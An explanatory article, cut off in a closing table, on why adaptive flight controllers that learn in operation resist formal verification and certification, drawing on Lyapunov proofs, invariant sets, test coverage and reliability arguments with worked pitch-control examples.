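# Why it is hard to formally verify controllers that keep learning while they run

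## Adaptive controllers and what it means to verify one

An adaptive controller is a control system that changes its own parameters while it operates, using data from the machine it controls. Engineers proposed the first ones in the 1950s, and many recent designs contain a neural network. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that every behaviour of a model satisfies a stated property, for example that an aircraft's nose never strays more than ten degrees from the commanded angle. Engineers have well-tested methods for verifying controllers that do not change during operation. Adaptive controllers are much harder to verify because, after the first second of flight, the controller may already differ from the one in the proof.

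### The loop

An autopilot can hold an aircraft's pitch, the angle of its nose above the horizon. A sensor measures the pitch, and a computer compares the measurement with the commanded angle and moves the elevator, a hinged surface on the tail. This changes the pitch, and the cycle repeats many times a second. Engineers call the aircraft the plant and the computer's program the controller. The control law is the formula in the controller that turns measurements into elevator commands.

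The plant and controller form a closed loop, each acting on the other. Åström and Murray (2006), in *Feedback Systems*, use the word feedback for any such mutual influence between two changing systems, and they warn that ordinary cause-and-effect reasoning about it is circular. Badly designed feedback can produce oscillation or runaway behaviour. Stability and safety are therefore properties of the whole loop, and nobody can establish them by inspecting the controller alone.

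A one-parameter plant from Landau, Lozano and colleagues (2011), in *Adaptive Control*, is small enough to show the mechanics. Let y(t) be the deviation of the pitch from its commanded value, in degrees, at time step t, and let u(t) be the effect of the elevator:

y(t+1) = a·y(t) + u(t)

The number a stands for the aircraft: its shape, weight and speed. With the control law u(t) = −k·y(t), the closed loop becomes

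y(t+1) = (a − k)·y(t)

Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that a = 0.9 and the designer wants each deviation to halve at every step. The right setting, or gain, is k = 0.4. If damage to the tail then raises a to 1.5, the same controller multiplies the deviation by 1.1 at each step, and the nose drifts further off course.

### Stored gains, frozen networks and learning in flight

People apply the words "adaptive" and "learning" to controllers that have little in common. Gain scheduling is the most common technique in flight control. Designers work out gains for many flight conditions, store them in a table, and program the flight computer to look up the right set from airspeed, altitude and the aircraft's configuration. Landau and colleagues call this "open-loop adaptive control" because the system doesn't measure whether the new gains helped. But *Verification of Adaptive Systems*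 (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, classes gain scheduling as non-adaptive.

Jacklin (2008), in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*, explains that a controller using a table of gains is an ordinary fixed controller at any one flight condition, so engineers can check each stored set of gains separately by simulation and flight test. The table works only while the relation between what the sensors measure and how the aircraft responds stays fixed. A damaged tail breaks that relation because it changes the aircraft's response but not the airspeed reading.

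A neural network is also fixed if engineers freeze it after training. Wilkinson and colleagues describe an in-flight fuel gauge by Goodrich and Barron Associates. The shape of the tanks and the nonlinearity of the sensors ruled out a formula, and a look-up table needed a lot of memory. The developers trained a network on data from a detailed model of the fuel system and compared its readings with separate data. They then used analysis to bound how far its output could stray between the test points, and fixed its weights. After that, the concerns were much the same as for a conventional gauge. The study's safety list for frozen networks contains one unusual item, a demonstration that nothing can switch the learning back on in flight.

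An adaptive controller in the strict sense keeps learning while it runs. Its inner loop corrects the pitch, and an outer loop measures how well the inner loop performs and changes k. The learned component is the part whose parameters come from data, often a neural network. The learning rule, which control theorists call the adaptation law, is the fixed formula that turns incoming data into parameter changes. A version is the controller with its parameters as they stand at one moment. Learning changes the version, but the learning rule and the controller's structure stay as designed. As Landau and colleagues state, this assumes that for every plant that might occur, some setting of the parameters in that structure meets the specification, so the learning rule only has to find it.

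The outer loop makes the adaptive system nonlinear, even when the plant and every version of the controller are linear, because the gain depends on measurements and also multiplies them. The changing gain k is in effect another state variable, so a description of the system at one instant has to include k as well as y.

### Why let a controller change in flight

With a fine enough grid, gain scheduling can cover almost any set of conditions listed in advance. Jacklin's case for adaptation begins with conditions that no finite list can cover, since each degree of control-surface failure and each extent of wing damage would need its own entry. He says uses under development include recovery from damage and aerodynamic upsets, as well as autonomous flight in air and space. Plants also change in ordinary operation. A robot arm responds differently with each load it picks up, and the inertia of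 the spool on a wiring machine changes as the machine runs. Adaptation can tune the controller and then fade out if the plant is unknown but constant, but it has to continue most of the time if the plant keeps changing, which leaves no final version of the controller to verify.

The obvious alternative to adaptive control is robust control, a single fixed design that tolerates a range of plants. In their textbook, Landau and colleagues compare the two in a simulation in which the plant's natural frequency drops from 1 to 0.6 radians per second midway through the run. A conventional fixed controller performed much worse after the change. A robust controller was slightly slower before the change but still performed acceptably after it. Adding adaptation to the conventional controller restored the original performance after a transient, but a small high-frequency oscillation remained. The oscillation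 came from unmodelled dynamics, which are plant behaviour that the design model omits, because the controller was fitting a second-order model to a third-order plant. Filtering the data removed the oscillation but slowed the adaptation somewhat. Landau and colleagues recommend doing the robust design first and adding adaptation only if the range of plants is still too wide.

### Direct and indirect adaptation

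An indirect scheme first estimates the plant and then computes the controller from the estimate, as though the estimate were exact. A direct scheme has no separate plant model and adjusts the controller's parameters using the difference between the desired response and the actual one. In the best-known form, model reference adaptive control, a reference model running alongside the plant generates the desired response. Landau and colleagues trace both ideas to 1958 papers, the direct scheme to one by Whitaker and colleagues and the indirect scheme to one by Kalman. According to *From Model-Based and Adaptive Control to Evolving Fuzzy Control* (2025), direct adaptation came out of aircraft control and indirect adaptation out of digital process control.

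In the pitch example the schemes are one subtraction apart. An indirect controller estimates a and sets k to the estimate minus 0.5. A direct controller estimates the correct gain itself, and a simple learning rule for doing so is

k(t+1) = k(t) + γ·y(t)·e(t+1), where e(t+1) = y(t+1) − 0.5·y(t)

Here e is the shortfall from the halving the designer asked for, and γ (the adaptation gain) sets the speed of learning. Like nearly all such rules, this one computes the new parameter by adding a correction from the latest measurement to the old one.

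On the damaged aircraft, a = 1.5 and the correct gain is 1.0. With γ = 0.5 and a starting deviation of one degree, the deviation first grows to 1.1 and then falls to 0.88, 0.54 and 0.31, while the gain k climbs from 0.4 through 0.70 and 0.88 to 0.93. The gain settles near 0.94 and never reaches 1.0, because once the deviation has died away, the rule has no error left to learn from. Parameters converge to their correct values only under persistent excitation, which means the data vary enough for the learning rule to identify those values. Engineers can inject a test signal to provide this variety, though Jacklin notes that it improves learning but makes steady control worse.

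Flight-control designers often keep a fixed controller and have a learning algorithm add a correction to the controller's command. Wilkinson and colleagues call this adaptive augmentation. It usually counts as a direct method, although the algorithm adapts only the correction and leaves the original gains unchanged.

A neural network can take either role. In a direct scheme it supplies the command or the correction. The correction should cancel an unknown effect Δ(x), such as the extra pitching moment from a bent tail, where x is the state of the aircraft. The network's output is Wᵀφ(x), where φ is a list of fixed functions and W is the weights that the learning rule adjusts. The approximation error is Δ(x) − Wᵀφ(x), and some of it generally remains even with the best possible weights, because a finite network cannot match every function exactly. *Verification for Machine Learning, Autonomy,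 and Neural Networks Survey* (Xiang, Musau and colleagues, 2018) describes a direct design of this sort with one hidden layer of Gaussian units, whose tracking error converges to a small neighbourhood of zero. It also describes a design with two recurrent networks, in which one learns a model of the plant and the other uses that model to compute the command.

### What a proof about a fixed controller contains

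Verifying a fixed controller requires a model, a property to prove and an argument that covers every state. The model is usually a differential equation dx/dt = f(x, u), where the state x contains the relevant changing quantities, such as pitch, pitch rate and airspeed, and u is the command. Substituting the control law for u leaves an equation in x alone, dx/dt = F(x). A point where F(x) = 0 is an equilibrium, meaning that the system stays there if undisturbed. By convention, the coordinates are chosen so that the equilibrium is at x = 0.

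An equilibrium at x = 0 is stable if small disturbances stay small. In symbols, for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that |x(0)| < δ implies |x(t)| < ε at all later times. If x(t) also tends to 0, the equilibrium is asymptotically stable.

Safety means that the loop never enters a forbidden state. Given a set X₀ of possible starting states and a set Xᵤ of unsafe ones, the loop is safe if x(0) in X₀ implies that x(t) is outside Xᵤ for all t ≥ 0. Neither stability nor safety implies the other. A stable loop can overshoot into a stall on its way back to equilibrium, and a safe loop can oscillate forever within its limits.

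Solving the equation from every starting state is normally impossible. The standard way round this, due to Lyapunov, is to find an energy-like function V of the state with

V(0) = 0, V(x) > 0 for every other x, and dV/dt = ∇V(x)·F(x) ≤ 0

If V is positive everywhere except at the equilibrium and never increases along a trajectory, the equilibrium is stable. If V strictly decreases along trajectories everywhere except at the equilibrium, the stability is asymptotic, and it holds from every starting state if V also grows without limit far from the origin. For a linear loop dx/dt = Ax, finding V is mechanical. The usual method, which Jacklin describes, is to set V(x) = xᵀPx, choose any symmetric positive-definite matrix Q, and solve AᵀP + PA = −Q for P. The loop is asymptotically stable exactly when this equation has a positive-definite solution. For polynomial systems, sum-of-squares programming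 has replaced much of the guesswork with computation.

The pitch loop moves in steps, so V must fall from one step to the next. With V = y², the change is ((a − k)² − 1)·y², which is negative for every non-zero y exactly when |a − k| < 1. For k = 0.4, this proves asymptotic stability from every starting deviation for every aircraft with a between −0.6 and 1.4, a range that excludes the damaged aircraft, which has a = 1.5.

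Safety proofs use invariant sets. A set S is invariant if a closed loop that starts in S stays in S, meaning that x(0) in S implies x(t) in S for all t ≥ 0. Suppose gusts push the healthy aircraft by up to one degree per step, so that y(t+1) = 0.5·y(t) + d with |d| ≤ 1. The deviations between −2 and 2 then form an invariant set, because |y| ≤ 2 implies |0.5·y + d| ≤ 1 + 1 = 2. An aircraft that starts in this set stays within two degrees of zero, well inside a ten-degree limit, although the gusts keep it from settling at zero.

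A barrier certificate packs the same kind of argument into a function B with three conditions:

B(x) ≤ 0 on X₀, B(x) > 0 on Xᵤ, and ∇B(x)·F(x) ≤ 0 for every x

B starts at or below zero, is above zero wherever the state is unsafe, and cannot rise along a trajectory, so no trajectory from the start reaches the unsafe region. For the aircraft in gusts, B(y) = y² − 4 satisfies these conditions, with the third in its stepwise form, which requires that if B is at or below zero at one step, it is also at or below zero at the next.

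Invariant sets are also useful while the system runs. A run-time monitor is a program that checks a stated condition during operation and can trigger a switch to a fallback controller, a simple controller that has been verified. The switch has to happen inside the recoverable set, the states from which the fallback controller can still keep the plant safe. If engineers know an invariant set of the loop with the fallback controller, and that set contains no unsafe states, they can be sure that every state in it is recoverable.

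### Tests, simulations and proofs

A flight test runs the controller on the real plant, with the actuator lag and structural bending that the equations leave out. The test can expose faults, but a successful one shows only that this version of the controller behaved acceptably on that flight. It could still fail in conditions that were not flown.

Simulation replaces the plant with a model, so tests are easy to repeat and can include cases too dangerous to fly, such as severe wing damage. However, it is hard to cover enough cases. Jacklin describes the usual practice of choosing several values for each parameter and testing every combination. Three parameters with five values each require 125 runs, while ten require almost ten million, and the cases between the chosen values remain untested. Search tools can choose runs more efficiently. RASCLE, from NASA's Langley Research Center, follows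 the direction in which stability deteriorates fastest. Model checking software avoids gaps by exploring every reachable state of a finite model, but someone must first convert the continuous quantities into discrete ones.

How much one run reveals about others depends on the controller. With the fixed gain, tripling the initial deviation from one degree to three triples every later deviation. With the learning rule above, the damaged aircraft recovers from one degree, but from three degrees the first correction raises k from 0.4 to 3.1, past the correct value of 1.0, and the deviations that follow are 3.3, −5.3 and −52 degrees. The run from one degree gives no sign of this fault, which control theorists know well and fix by scaling the correction down when y is large.

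A proof covers every starting state, including those that no grid of test points would contain, but it holds only for the model. If an aircraft's elevator lags behind its command and the model omits that lag, the aircraft may oscillate even though the theorem is still true of the model.

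## Why tests and proofs of a fixed controller stop applying

A single learning step can turn a controller that passed every test into an unstable one. Consider a plant whose deviation x grows by a fifth at each step unless the controller corrects it:

x(next) = 1.2x + u, with the control law u = −kx

The closed loop is x(next) = (1.2 − k)x, which is stable for every gain k between 0.2 and 2.2. Suppose engineers test the controller with k = 1. Each deviation shrinks to a fifth of its size at the next step, and a Lyapunov proof with V = x² confirms this for every state.

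Suppose the controller also has a learning rule, invented for this example, that adds 0.6x² to the gain, k, at every step, so that larger deviations lead to stronger corrections. A gust pushes x to 1.5. The rule adds 0.6 × 2.25 = 1.35 to k, which becomes 2.35, and the loop now multiplies the deviation by 1.2 − 2.35 = −1.15. Even if k stays at 2.35, the deviation alternates in sign and grows by 15% a step: 1.5, −1.73, 1.98, −2.28. If the learning continues, k rises at every step and the deviation grows even faster.

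The test and the proof are still correct for k = 1, but the controller stopped using that value when the gust arrived. A sensible designer would cap the gain or scale down the correction. Showing that the cap works would require a new argument about the learning rule, because the results for k = 1 don't apply to it.

Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues explained in *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools* (2005) that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified airborne software under the DO-178B standard, and that the software had to behave in service as it did in testing. A learning controller can depart from its tested behaviour at the first update.

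Gabor, Kiermeier and colleagues (2018), in *Adapting Quality Assurance to Adaptive Systems*, define a self-adaptive system as a sequence of systems, each built from the one before and meeting all the goals that the earlier ones met. The controller above fails that condition at its first update, so by this definition it isn't self-adaptive. The definition is useful mainly because it states what a verifier would have to prove. Gabor and colleagues conclude that the tests must adapt too, and propose a pool of test cases that evolves in competition with the system. That could expose faults during development, but in flight the next version takes over within a fraction of a second, which is too soon for anyone to run a new set of tests first.

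### Results that depend on assumptions

Sheldon and Mili (2004), in *Characterizing Software Quality Assurance Methods*, give a compact way to see which part of a verification result fails. They describe each method by its goal, the specification it refers to, its assumption, its certainty and the way it works. They write a result as

P(S ≥ R | A) = p

S is the program, R is the specification, and A is the assumption. The symbol ≥ stands for the goal, such as correctness. The formula means that if A holds, S meets R with probability p.

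A successful test supports two claims of this kind. The first, that the program is correct on the test data, is certain but covers very little. The second, that the program is probably correct on other inputs, depends on the test data representing those inputs, which Sheldon and Mili call "usually a doubtful proposition". A proof has p = 1, but only if the real environment matches the model built into the method.

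In the example, S is the controller with k = 1 and R is the requirement that every deviation be smaller than the last. A only has to require that the plant's true coefficient be between 0 and 2, so an error in the model of the aircraft would probably not invalidate the proof. The proof allows no such range for k, because k is part of S. After the gust, A is still true, but k has changed, so the proof no longer applies to the controller that is running.

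One repair is to add "the gain k stays between 0.3 and 2.1" to the assumption A. In this one-dimensional loop, the proof then covers every controller with a gain in that range, even if k changes at each step. But someone still has to show that the learning rule keeps k in that range for all the data it might receive.

Sheldon and Mili say that testers assume a test environment at least as demanding as the operating one. This assumption is weakest in the conditions that justify an adaptive controller, because designers use adaptation to handle damage they cannot fully list in advance. The controller's own commands also affect the data it learns from, so testers cannot simply prepare those data beforehand. Mili, Jiang and colleagues (2004), in *Towards the verification and validation of online learning systems*, conclude that traditional testing and proving cannot certify online adaptive systems,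 because these methods rely on assumptions that such systems do not meet.

Sheldon and Mili are more hopeful. Their rules for combining results apply to adaptive programs as well as fixed ones. For instance, if a program meets each of two specifications with probability 0.99, and the two events are independent, it meets both with probability of about 0.98. They leave applying the rules to adaptive systems for later work, and independence looks doubtful in those systems because one bad update could make the loop both unstable and unsafe.

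A proof holds only for the model it is based on, even if the controller is fixed. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that engineers in other fields guard against a mismatch between model and product with a design margin, such as making a part stronger than its expected load requires. Software often has no clear equivalent of load. The mismatch is worse for an adaptive flight controller because it is meant to keep working when the plant changes. Jacklin notes that a Lyapunov proof needs the plant's equations for every flight condition of interest, and that if damage alters them, the proof no longer establishes anything about stability.

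### The effect of past data

A fixed controller's response depends on the present state of the plant, but a learning controller's response also depends on what has happened to it before. If the example starts again with k = 1 and learning switched on, and a gust pushes x to 1, the deviation goes to −0.4, then 0.2, then −0.1, and dies away. The controller appears to pass, but the gain has settled at 1.73. When an identical gust arrives later, k jumps to 2.33 and the deviation diverges. A tester who restarts the controller before each single-gust test will never see this failure, however many tests they run.

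A complete test case for a controller that keeps learning has to specify the learned parameters as well as the flight condition. Suppose four quantities describe the condition, such as airspeed, altitude, weight and balance, and engineers test five values of each. A fixed controller needs 5⁴ = 625 runs. Adding six learned weights, also at five values each, raises the total to 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 runs, which would take a single computer more than 18 years at one minute a run. Jacklin and colleagues say that the networks and models in modern control typically have dozens of parameters. According to Jacklin, engineers usually respond by varying the parameters very sparsely, which leaves large parts of the state space unexplored and would not be acceptable for certification.

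Engineers have built tools to make better use of a limited number of test runs. Jacklin and colleagues describe the Automated Neural Flight Controller Test tool, which generates combinations of inputs, scores each run against the user's failure criteria and uses a genetic algorithm to explore the input ranges. At NASA's Ames Research Center, another group limited the number of combinations, then used clustering software and a machine-learning program to identify the critical parameter ranges. Both methods make engineers more likely to find a fault, but neither shows that no faults remain.

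Random sampling avoids the multiplication. If 3,000 randomly drawn runs all succeed, an engineer can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than one case in a thousand would fail, regardless of the number of parameters. But the claim applies only to the distribution from which the runs were drawn. Engineers may have decent statistics on airspeeds and gusts, but the distribution of learned weights depends on the learning rule and on everything the aircraft has encountered. Jacklin adds that flight safety also requires stability at the corner cases, and random draws rarely include those.

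Model checking needs discrete values, so for a learning controller the engineer has to round the weights too. Coarse rounding can skip states that matter, but making it finer brings back the problem of having too many states to check.

The starting values of a controller's parameters also affect what it learns. Many learning rules adjust parameters in whichever direction reduces the error fastest. Jacklin and colleagues show how such a rule can settle in a local minimum, where every small change increases the error although a better solution exists elsewhere. From a different starting value, the same rule would find the better solution. Always starting from the same values would make the outcome more repeatable, but they reject this as infeasible because the controller may have to restart in flight after a reboot or when the pilot switches adaptation on. *Monitoring techniques for an online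 neuro-adaptive controller* also cites formal analysis of certain families of neural networks suggesting that changes in the learning data significantly affect behaviour.

### Requirements that are hard to write

Engineers can only test software against a requirement, and DO-178B recommends testable requirements, with figures for things like accuracy and timing. Such a requirement is hard to write for a learning rule. The natural choice is to require that the rule find the correct weights quickly enough, but according to Jacklin, correct weights may not exist, and if they do, there may be many sets of them.

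He gives the example of two accelerometers some distance apart on a wing that measure the same acceleration. Suppose a network's output should equal the sum of the two readings, and the network computes w₁a₁ + w₂a₂. As long as the readings agree, only w₁ + w₂ affects the output. Weights of 1 and 1 give the right answer, and so do −8 and 10. A requirement that w₁ be within 5% of its correct value would mean nothing here. A requirement on the output alone would pass both sets, yet they are not equally safe. If the wing bends and the readings become 1.0 and 1.1, the first set gives 2.1, which is correct, and the second gives 3.0. (If the data never vary enough, the learning may also stop before it reaches any correct set.)

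Flight-control engineers normally specify how far a loop must be from instability. The gain margin is the factor by which the loop's gain can increase before the loop becomes unstable, and the phase margin is the corresponding allowance for delay. In the example, the gain margin is 2.2 at k = 1. It falls to about 1.27 after the first gust of size 1, and at k = 2.35 it is below 1, so the loop is unstable. The margin was meant to cover errors in the engineers' knowledge of the plant, but the learning rule has used it up by increasing the gain.

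Jacklin explains that engineers can compute the margins of an adaptive controller in simulation, one point at a time, or in flight during periods of steady behaviour, so his stronger claim that the margins have no meaning, because the system is never constant, goes a little too far. NASA's Dryden Flight Research Center developed a method that estimated the margins of the X-38, a crew return vehicle, in flight by adding small test signals to the elevator and rudder commands. The estimates agreed well with a nonlinear simulation. However, a margin computed in either way describes the loop at one moment and gives no assurance about the loop after the next gust.

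DO-178B also calls for test procedures and pass/fail criteria before anyone writes code. This order is hard to keep for adaptive controllers, because designers find acceptable adaptation gains by trial and error. A high gain speeds up learning but often causes rapid oscillation when the measurements are noisy, and designers usually find a compromise only in detailed simulation. Jacklin suggests testing the learning algorithm separately, on artificial aircraft models that have one known solution. This would show that the algorithm works under ideal conditions, but not that it works in a network with more weights than the problem needs.

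The requirement also depends on when the controller should be active. The small-aircraft manufacturer Cirrus introduced an autopilot with a wings-level button that can recover an aircraft from 75 degrees of roll and 50 degrees of pitch. Its makers certified it as an aid the pilot chooses to use. Jacklin thinks an adaptive controller that only the pilot can switch on might also qualify for a lower safety category, while one that acts automatically at all times would need much stronger evidence.

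### Why flying hours do not accumulate

It is impractical to fly even a controller with fixed software for long enough to show that it meets aviation's reliability targets. The most frequently quoted requirement, which Littlewood and Strigini trace to an FAA advisory circular, is fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour in civil transport aircraft. The figure formally leaves out software faults, an exemption they consider unreasonable. The requirement is less extreme than it looks, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure over a 30-year life, and each aircraft contains many critical systems.

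In 1993, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked out how much testing a similar target would take. If software fails with probability p on each input, the chance of at least one failure in n inputs is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A ten-hour flight at ten inputs a second has n = 360,000 inputs, so keeping the probability P of a failure during the flight at 10⁻⁹ requires a failure probability per input, p, of about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. The mean time to failure is then about 10¹⁰ hours. Testing one copy of the system would take, on average, more than a million years to produce one failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years. A single failure would also give a very poor estimate of the failure rate.

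This calculation assumes that p never changes. Butler and Finelli say in a footnote that a system whose failure probability varies over time would need even more testing, since the testers would have to estimate the probability separately for each point in the mission. A learning controller can present a different version to every input, and the formula becomes

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

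where each p belongs to the version running at that moment. Failure-free hours are evidence about the versions that ran. At ten updates a second there are up to 36,000 of them in an hour, each in control for a tenth of a second.

Littlewood and Strigini reach the same limit by another route. For an observer with no prior knowledge and a constant failure rate, the probability that software survives a further t hours after t₀ hours without failure is

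R(t) = t₀ / (t + t₀)

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 failure-free hours is one half, and the chance of another 9,000 is one in ten. Establishing an even chance of 10⁹ failure-free hours would take 10⁹ failure-free hours of testing. Strong prior beliefs can shorten the test, but the conclusion then depends almost entirely on those beliefs. For example, an observer who concludes from 1,000 hours of testing that the median time to failure is a million hours must essentially have believed it before the test.

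They also argue that when programmers change software after a failure, its earlier running time gives no firm assurance about the repaired program, because there is no limit to the harm a bad fix could do. The only way they see to gain high confidence in the fix is to run the repaired software for a long time without a failure caused by it. A learning controller's parameter updates also change software in service, and nobody reviews them.

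The comparison is somewhat unfair to learning controllers, because a programmer's fix can change anything in the program, while a learning rule changes only a few numbers in a fixed formula. Evidence about one version may well apply to versions with similar numbers. In the example, moving k from 1.00 to 1.01 changes the multiplier from 0.20 to 0.19, which hardly matters. But moving k from 2.19 to 2.21 makes a stable loop unstable. Hours flown by one version are evidence about the next only if somebody has shown that no such boundary lies between them.

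Statisticians use reliability growth models to analyze data from successive versions of a program, extrapolating from the times between failures as programmers remove bugs. Butler and Finelli fitted one to experimental data from a program whose failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six repairs. To reach the aviation target, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. These models suit adaptive controllers even less, because a learning rule responds to the latest data and can make the controller worse, so there may be no steady improvement to extrapolate.

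Redundancy does not solve the problem either. If two separately written programs each failed once in 10⁵ hours and their failures were independent, they would almost never fail together. But Littlewood and Strigini report experiments in which separately developed versions improved reliability by much less than independence would imply, partly because some inputs are hard for every version. Jacklin notes that two adaptive controllers may also reach the same end state by different routes, so a difference between their outputs along the way need not mean that either has failed.

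Cheap computing has eased part of this problem. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found, twenty years on, that engineers could now simulate very long tests. Confidence then depended more on whether they could trust the test equipment and the oracle, the procedure that decides whether each output is correct. For a learning controller, the oracle needs the requirement that engineers find so hard to write, and the simulator needs a realistic model of damage that nobody has specified.

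Fixed software can't be proved reliable to 10⁻⁹ either. Littlewood and Strigini observe that certifiers accept good development practice instead, because nobody can demonstrate that figure. But fixed software does have a service record, which combines the operating hours of many identical copies. If adaptive controllers keep their learned weights from one flight to the next, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft may contain 1,000 different versions.

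### Where the aviation standard becomes harder to meet

In 2008, Jacklin condensed DO-178B into his own list of 25 items and marked six that he thought were harder to satisfy for adaptive software. The second column below gives the reasons from his discussion.

| Harder item | Reason |
|---|---|
| Software performance requirements | The usual stability margins do not suit a loop whose gains change |
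| Software requirements and derived requirements | Correct parameter values may not exist or may not be unique |
| Software verification plan | No reliable procedure shows that learning reaches the right answer in time |
| Verification test cases and procedures | Designers tune by trial and error, so they lack test values fixed in advance |
| Plan for Software Aspects of Certification | The FAA had approved no adaptive flight controller that could serve as a precedent |
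| Software life-cycle data | Developers tend not to record the designs and settings that failed |

The other 19 include the source code, the executable code, the coding standards, configuration management and quality assurance. He added only that the safety assessment, which lists failure modes by severity, would be more complex. A learning rule is ordinary to program, and the main difficulties are deciding what the software should do and gathering evidence that it does it.

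### The reply that the learning rule never changes

Some developers of airborne software draw a stronger conclusion from this, that existing methods should be enough to certify adaptive software. Jacklin and colleagues credit the point to Santhanam, who argued in 2005 that adaptive software is deterministic, meaning that it always behaves the same way given the same inputs and initial conditions. On this view, the parameters are just stored data, like the running total in a calculator, and the code that flies is exactly the code that the engineers examined.

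Reviewers can read a learning controller's code, and static analysis tools, which examine code without running it, can look for faults such as uninitialised variables and arithmetic overflow. Jacklin and colleagues mention a tool that checked hundreds of thousands of lines of spacecraft code in under half an hour. Because the code is deterministic, engineers can also reproduce a failure by replaying the recorded inputs from the same starting parameters.

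Testers also have a stable object to work with if they test the whole learning program. *Scenario-Based Testing of Online Learning Programs*, by Demougeot, Trouilhet and colleagues, takes this approach with programs that build and update their models throughout execution. If a flight controller always began from the same weights, an operator could count each flight as one trial of the learning rule and add up the results. But most flights would be uneventful and would provide little evidence of how the rule responds to a broken tail.

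Determinism does not make an adaptive controller predictable, because no two flights supply the same inputs and measurement noise alone will send the parameters along different paths. For Jacklin and colleagues, the real problems are to show that learning is stable, repeatable, convergent and fast enough, which for an aircraft may mean within a few seconds. Jacklin also writes that a developer can produce requirements and test plans for an adaptive controller that follow DO-178B in form, but the standard contains no measure of whether they are adequate, and the FAA and its designated engineers have little experience by which to judge.

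The most valuable thing the reply offers is a fixed object for a proof. The example's two equations never change:

k(next) = k + 0.6x²
x(next) = (1.2 − k(next))·x

We can treat x and k together as the state and consider the set of states with k ≥ 1 and k + 1.25x² ≤ 1.9. From any state in this set, the next gain is at most 1.9, so the deviation shrinks to at most 0.7 of its size and its square to at most 0.49. The new value of k + 1.25x² is therefore at most k + 0.6x² + 0.61x² (after rounding), which is no larger than the old value, so the set is invariant. This proves that the controller, starting from k = 1, corrects any single deviation up to 0.84, and the proof covers every version of the controller that the rule produces on the way.

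The proof has to cover a nonlinear system with an extra state variable for each learned parameter, and every disturbance over the controller's whole life. After a gust of 0.84, the gain k settles near 1.45, and only deviations up to 0.60 are still inside the invariant set. Later gusts lower that limit further. Because this rule never lowers k, a long enough series of equal gusts drives k past 2.2, however small the gusts are.

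## What has to be shown when the controller keeps changing

The inequality k + 1.25x² ≤ 1.9 limits the gain and the deviation together. A safety proof for any controller that keeps learning needs a set of this kind. Let x be the state of the plant and θ the list of learned parameters. The pair (x, θ) is the joint state, and it moves by two rules:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), θ(t), d(t))
θ(t+1) = g(θ(t), m(t))

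Here f describes the plant under the current version of the controller, d is a disturbance such as a gust, g is the learning rule, and m is the measured data, including sensor noise. The property to prove is:

for every (x(0), θ(0)) in Z₀, every disturbance sequence in D, every data sequence the sensors could then produce, and every t ≥ 0, (x(t), θ(t)) is in S

Z₀ contains the allowed starting points, D the allowed disturbances, and S the safe joint states. The designer has to choose all three, and a proof does not cover a gust outside D.

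It is much easier to check the weaker claim that, for each θ in the permitted range, the plant stays safe if θ never changes. Engineers establish this when they test controller versions or prove them safe one at a time. But the claim doesn't cover a θ that changes in response to x while x is also changing.

### Stable versions that diverge in alternation

Consider a plant with two state variables, x₁ and x₂, and a controller with two settings. The closed loop is dx/dt = A₁x under one setting and dx/dt = A₂x under the other, where

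A₁ = [[−0.1, 1], [−10, −0.1]]
A₂ = [[−0.1, 10], [−1, −0.1]]

A₁ and A₂ both have the eigenvalues −0.1 ± 3.16i. If the controller keeps either setting, the state spirals in towards zero, making one turn every two seconds. Under A₁, the spiral is stretched so that x₂ swings about three times as far as x₁, and under A₂, x₁ swings about three times as far as x₂. Suppose the state starts within a distance of 1 from zero and must stay within 5. Under either fixed setting it never gets further away than 3.16, so each version is stable and safe.

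A state that starts at (1, 0) under A₁ reaches (0, −3.01), the far end of the A₁ spiral, after a quarter turn, which takes about 0.5 seconds. If the controller then changes to A₂, the next quarter turn takes the state to (−9.05, 0), well past the limit. Changing back to A₁ takes it to (0, 27.2) after another quarter turn, and one more change takes it to (82, 0), within two seconds of the start. Each of these quarter turns multiplies the distance from the origin by √10 × e^(−0.05), or about 3.01.

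The controller can do this without a clock by using A₁ when x₁ and x₂ have opposite signs and A₂ when they have the same sign. A learning rule that responds to the state could easily produce this pattern. Reversing the two choices makes the distance shrink to about 0.3 of its size at every quarter turn. A tester could therefore see either excellent damping or rapid divergence when the controller switches between the same two versions at the same rate.

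### A shared Lyapunov function, or time between changes

One remedy is a common Lyapunov function, a single function V that decreases under every version of the controller. If one exists, the controller can change version at any moment and V will keep decreasing. For the one-dimensional loop in the previous section, V = x² works for all gains between 0.2 and 2.2, which is why the gain could jump around within a slightly narrower range. A₁ and A₂ have no common Lyapunov function, because it would have to decrease along the path that diverges. If the four entries of −0.1 were all below −4.5, V = x₁² + x₂² would decrease under both settings, but that is more than 45 times the original damping.

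The other remedy is a minimum time between changes, which control theorists call a dwell time. Each setting has a Lyapunov function of its own:

V₁ = 10x₁² + x₂² and V₂ = x₁² + 10x₂²

Each falls at the rate α = 0.2 per second under its own setting. At a change of setting, the new function can be at most μ = 10 times as large as the old one. The state shrinks overall if the controller waits longer than

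τ = ln(μ)/α = ln(10)/0.2 ≈ 11.5 seconds

between changes. With that wait, the distance is back to 1 or less at every change, and the limit of 5 holds again. But a damaged aircraft may need its controller to learn within a few seconds.

The formula allows frequent changes if they are small. When the Lyapunov functions of consecutive versions differ by no more than 1%, μ is 1.01 and the required wait is 0.05 seconds. A learning rule can then update 20 times a second, although moving between A₁ and A₂ in such small steps still takes about 11.5 seconds each way under this bound. Slow learning is therefore easier to prove safe, but it is less useful after sudden damage.

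### Five objectives for an adaptive flight controller

A certifier needs more than stability under change. Wilkinson and colleagues drew up a list of system safety objectives around an example controller generalised from military and research aircraft. The controller updates its parameters against a model of the expected response, but uses the new values only after a trigger, such as a pilot's command or a failure reported by the aircraft's health-monitoring system. They left out genetic algorithms and programs that rewrite themselves, which looked extremely difficult to model.

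| Objective | Techniques listed |
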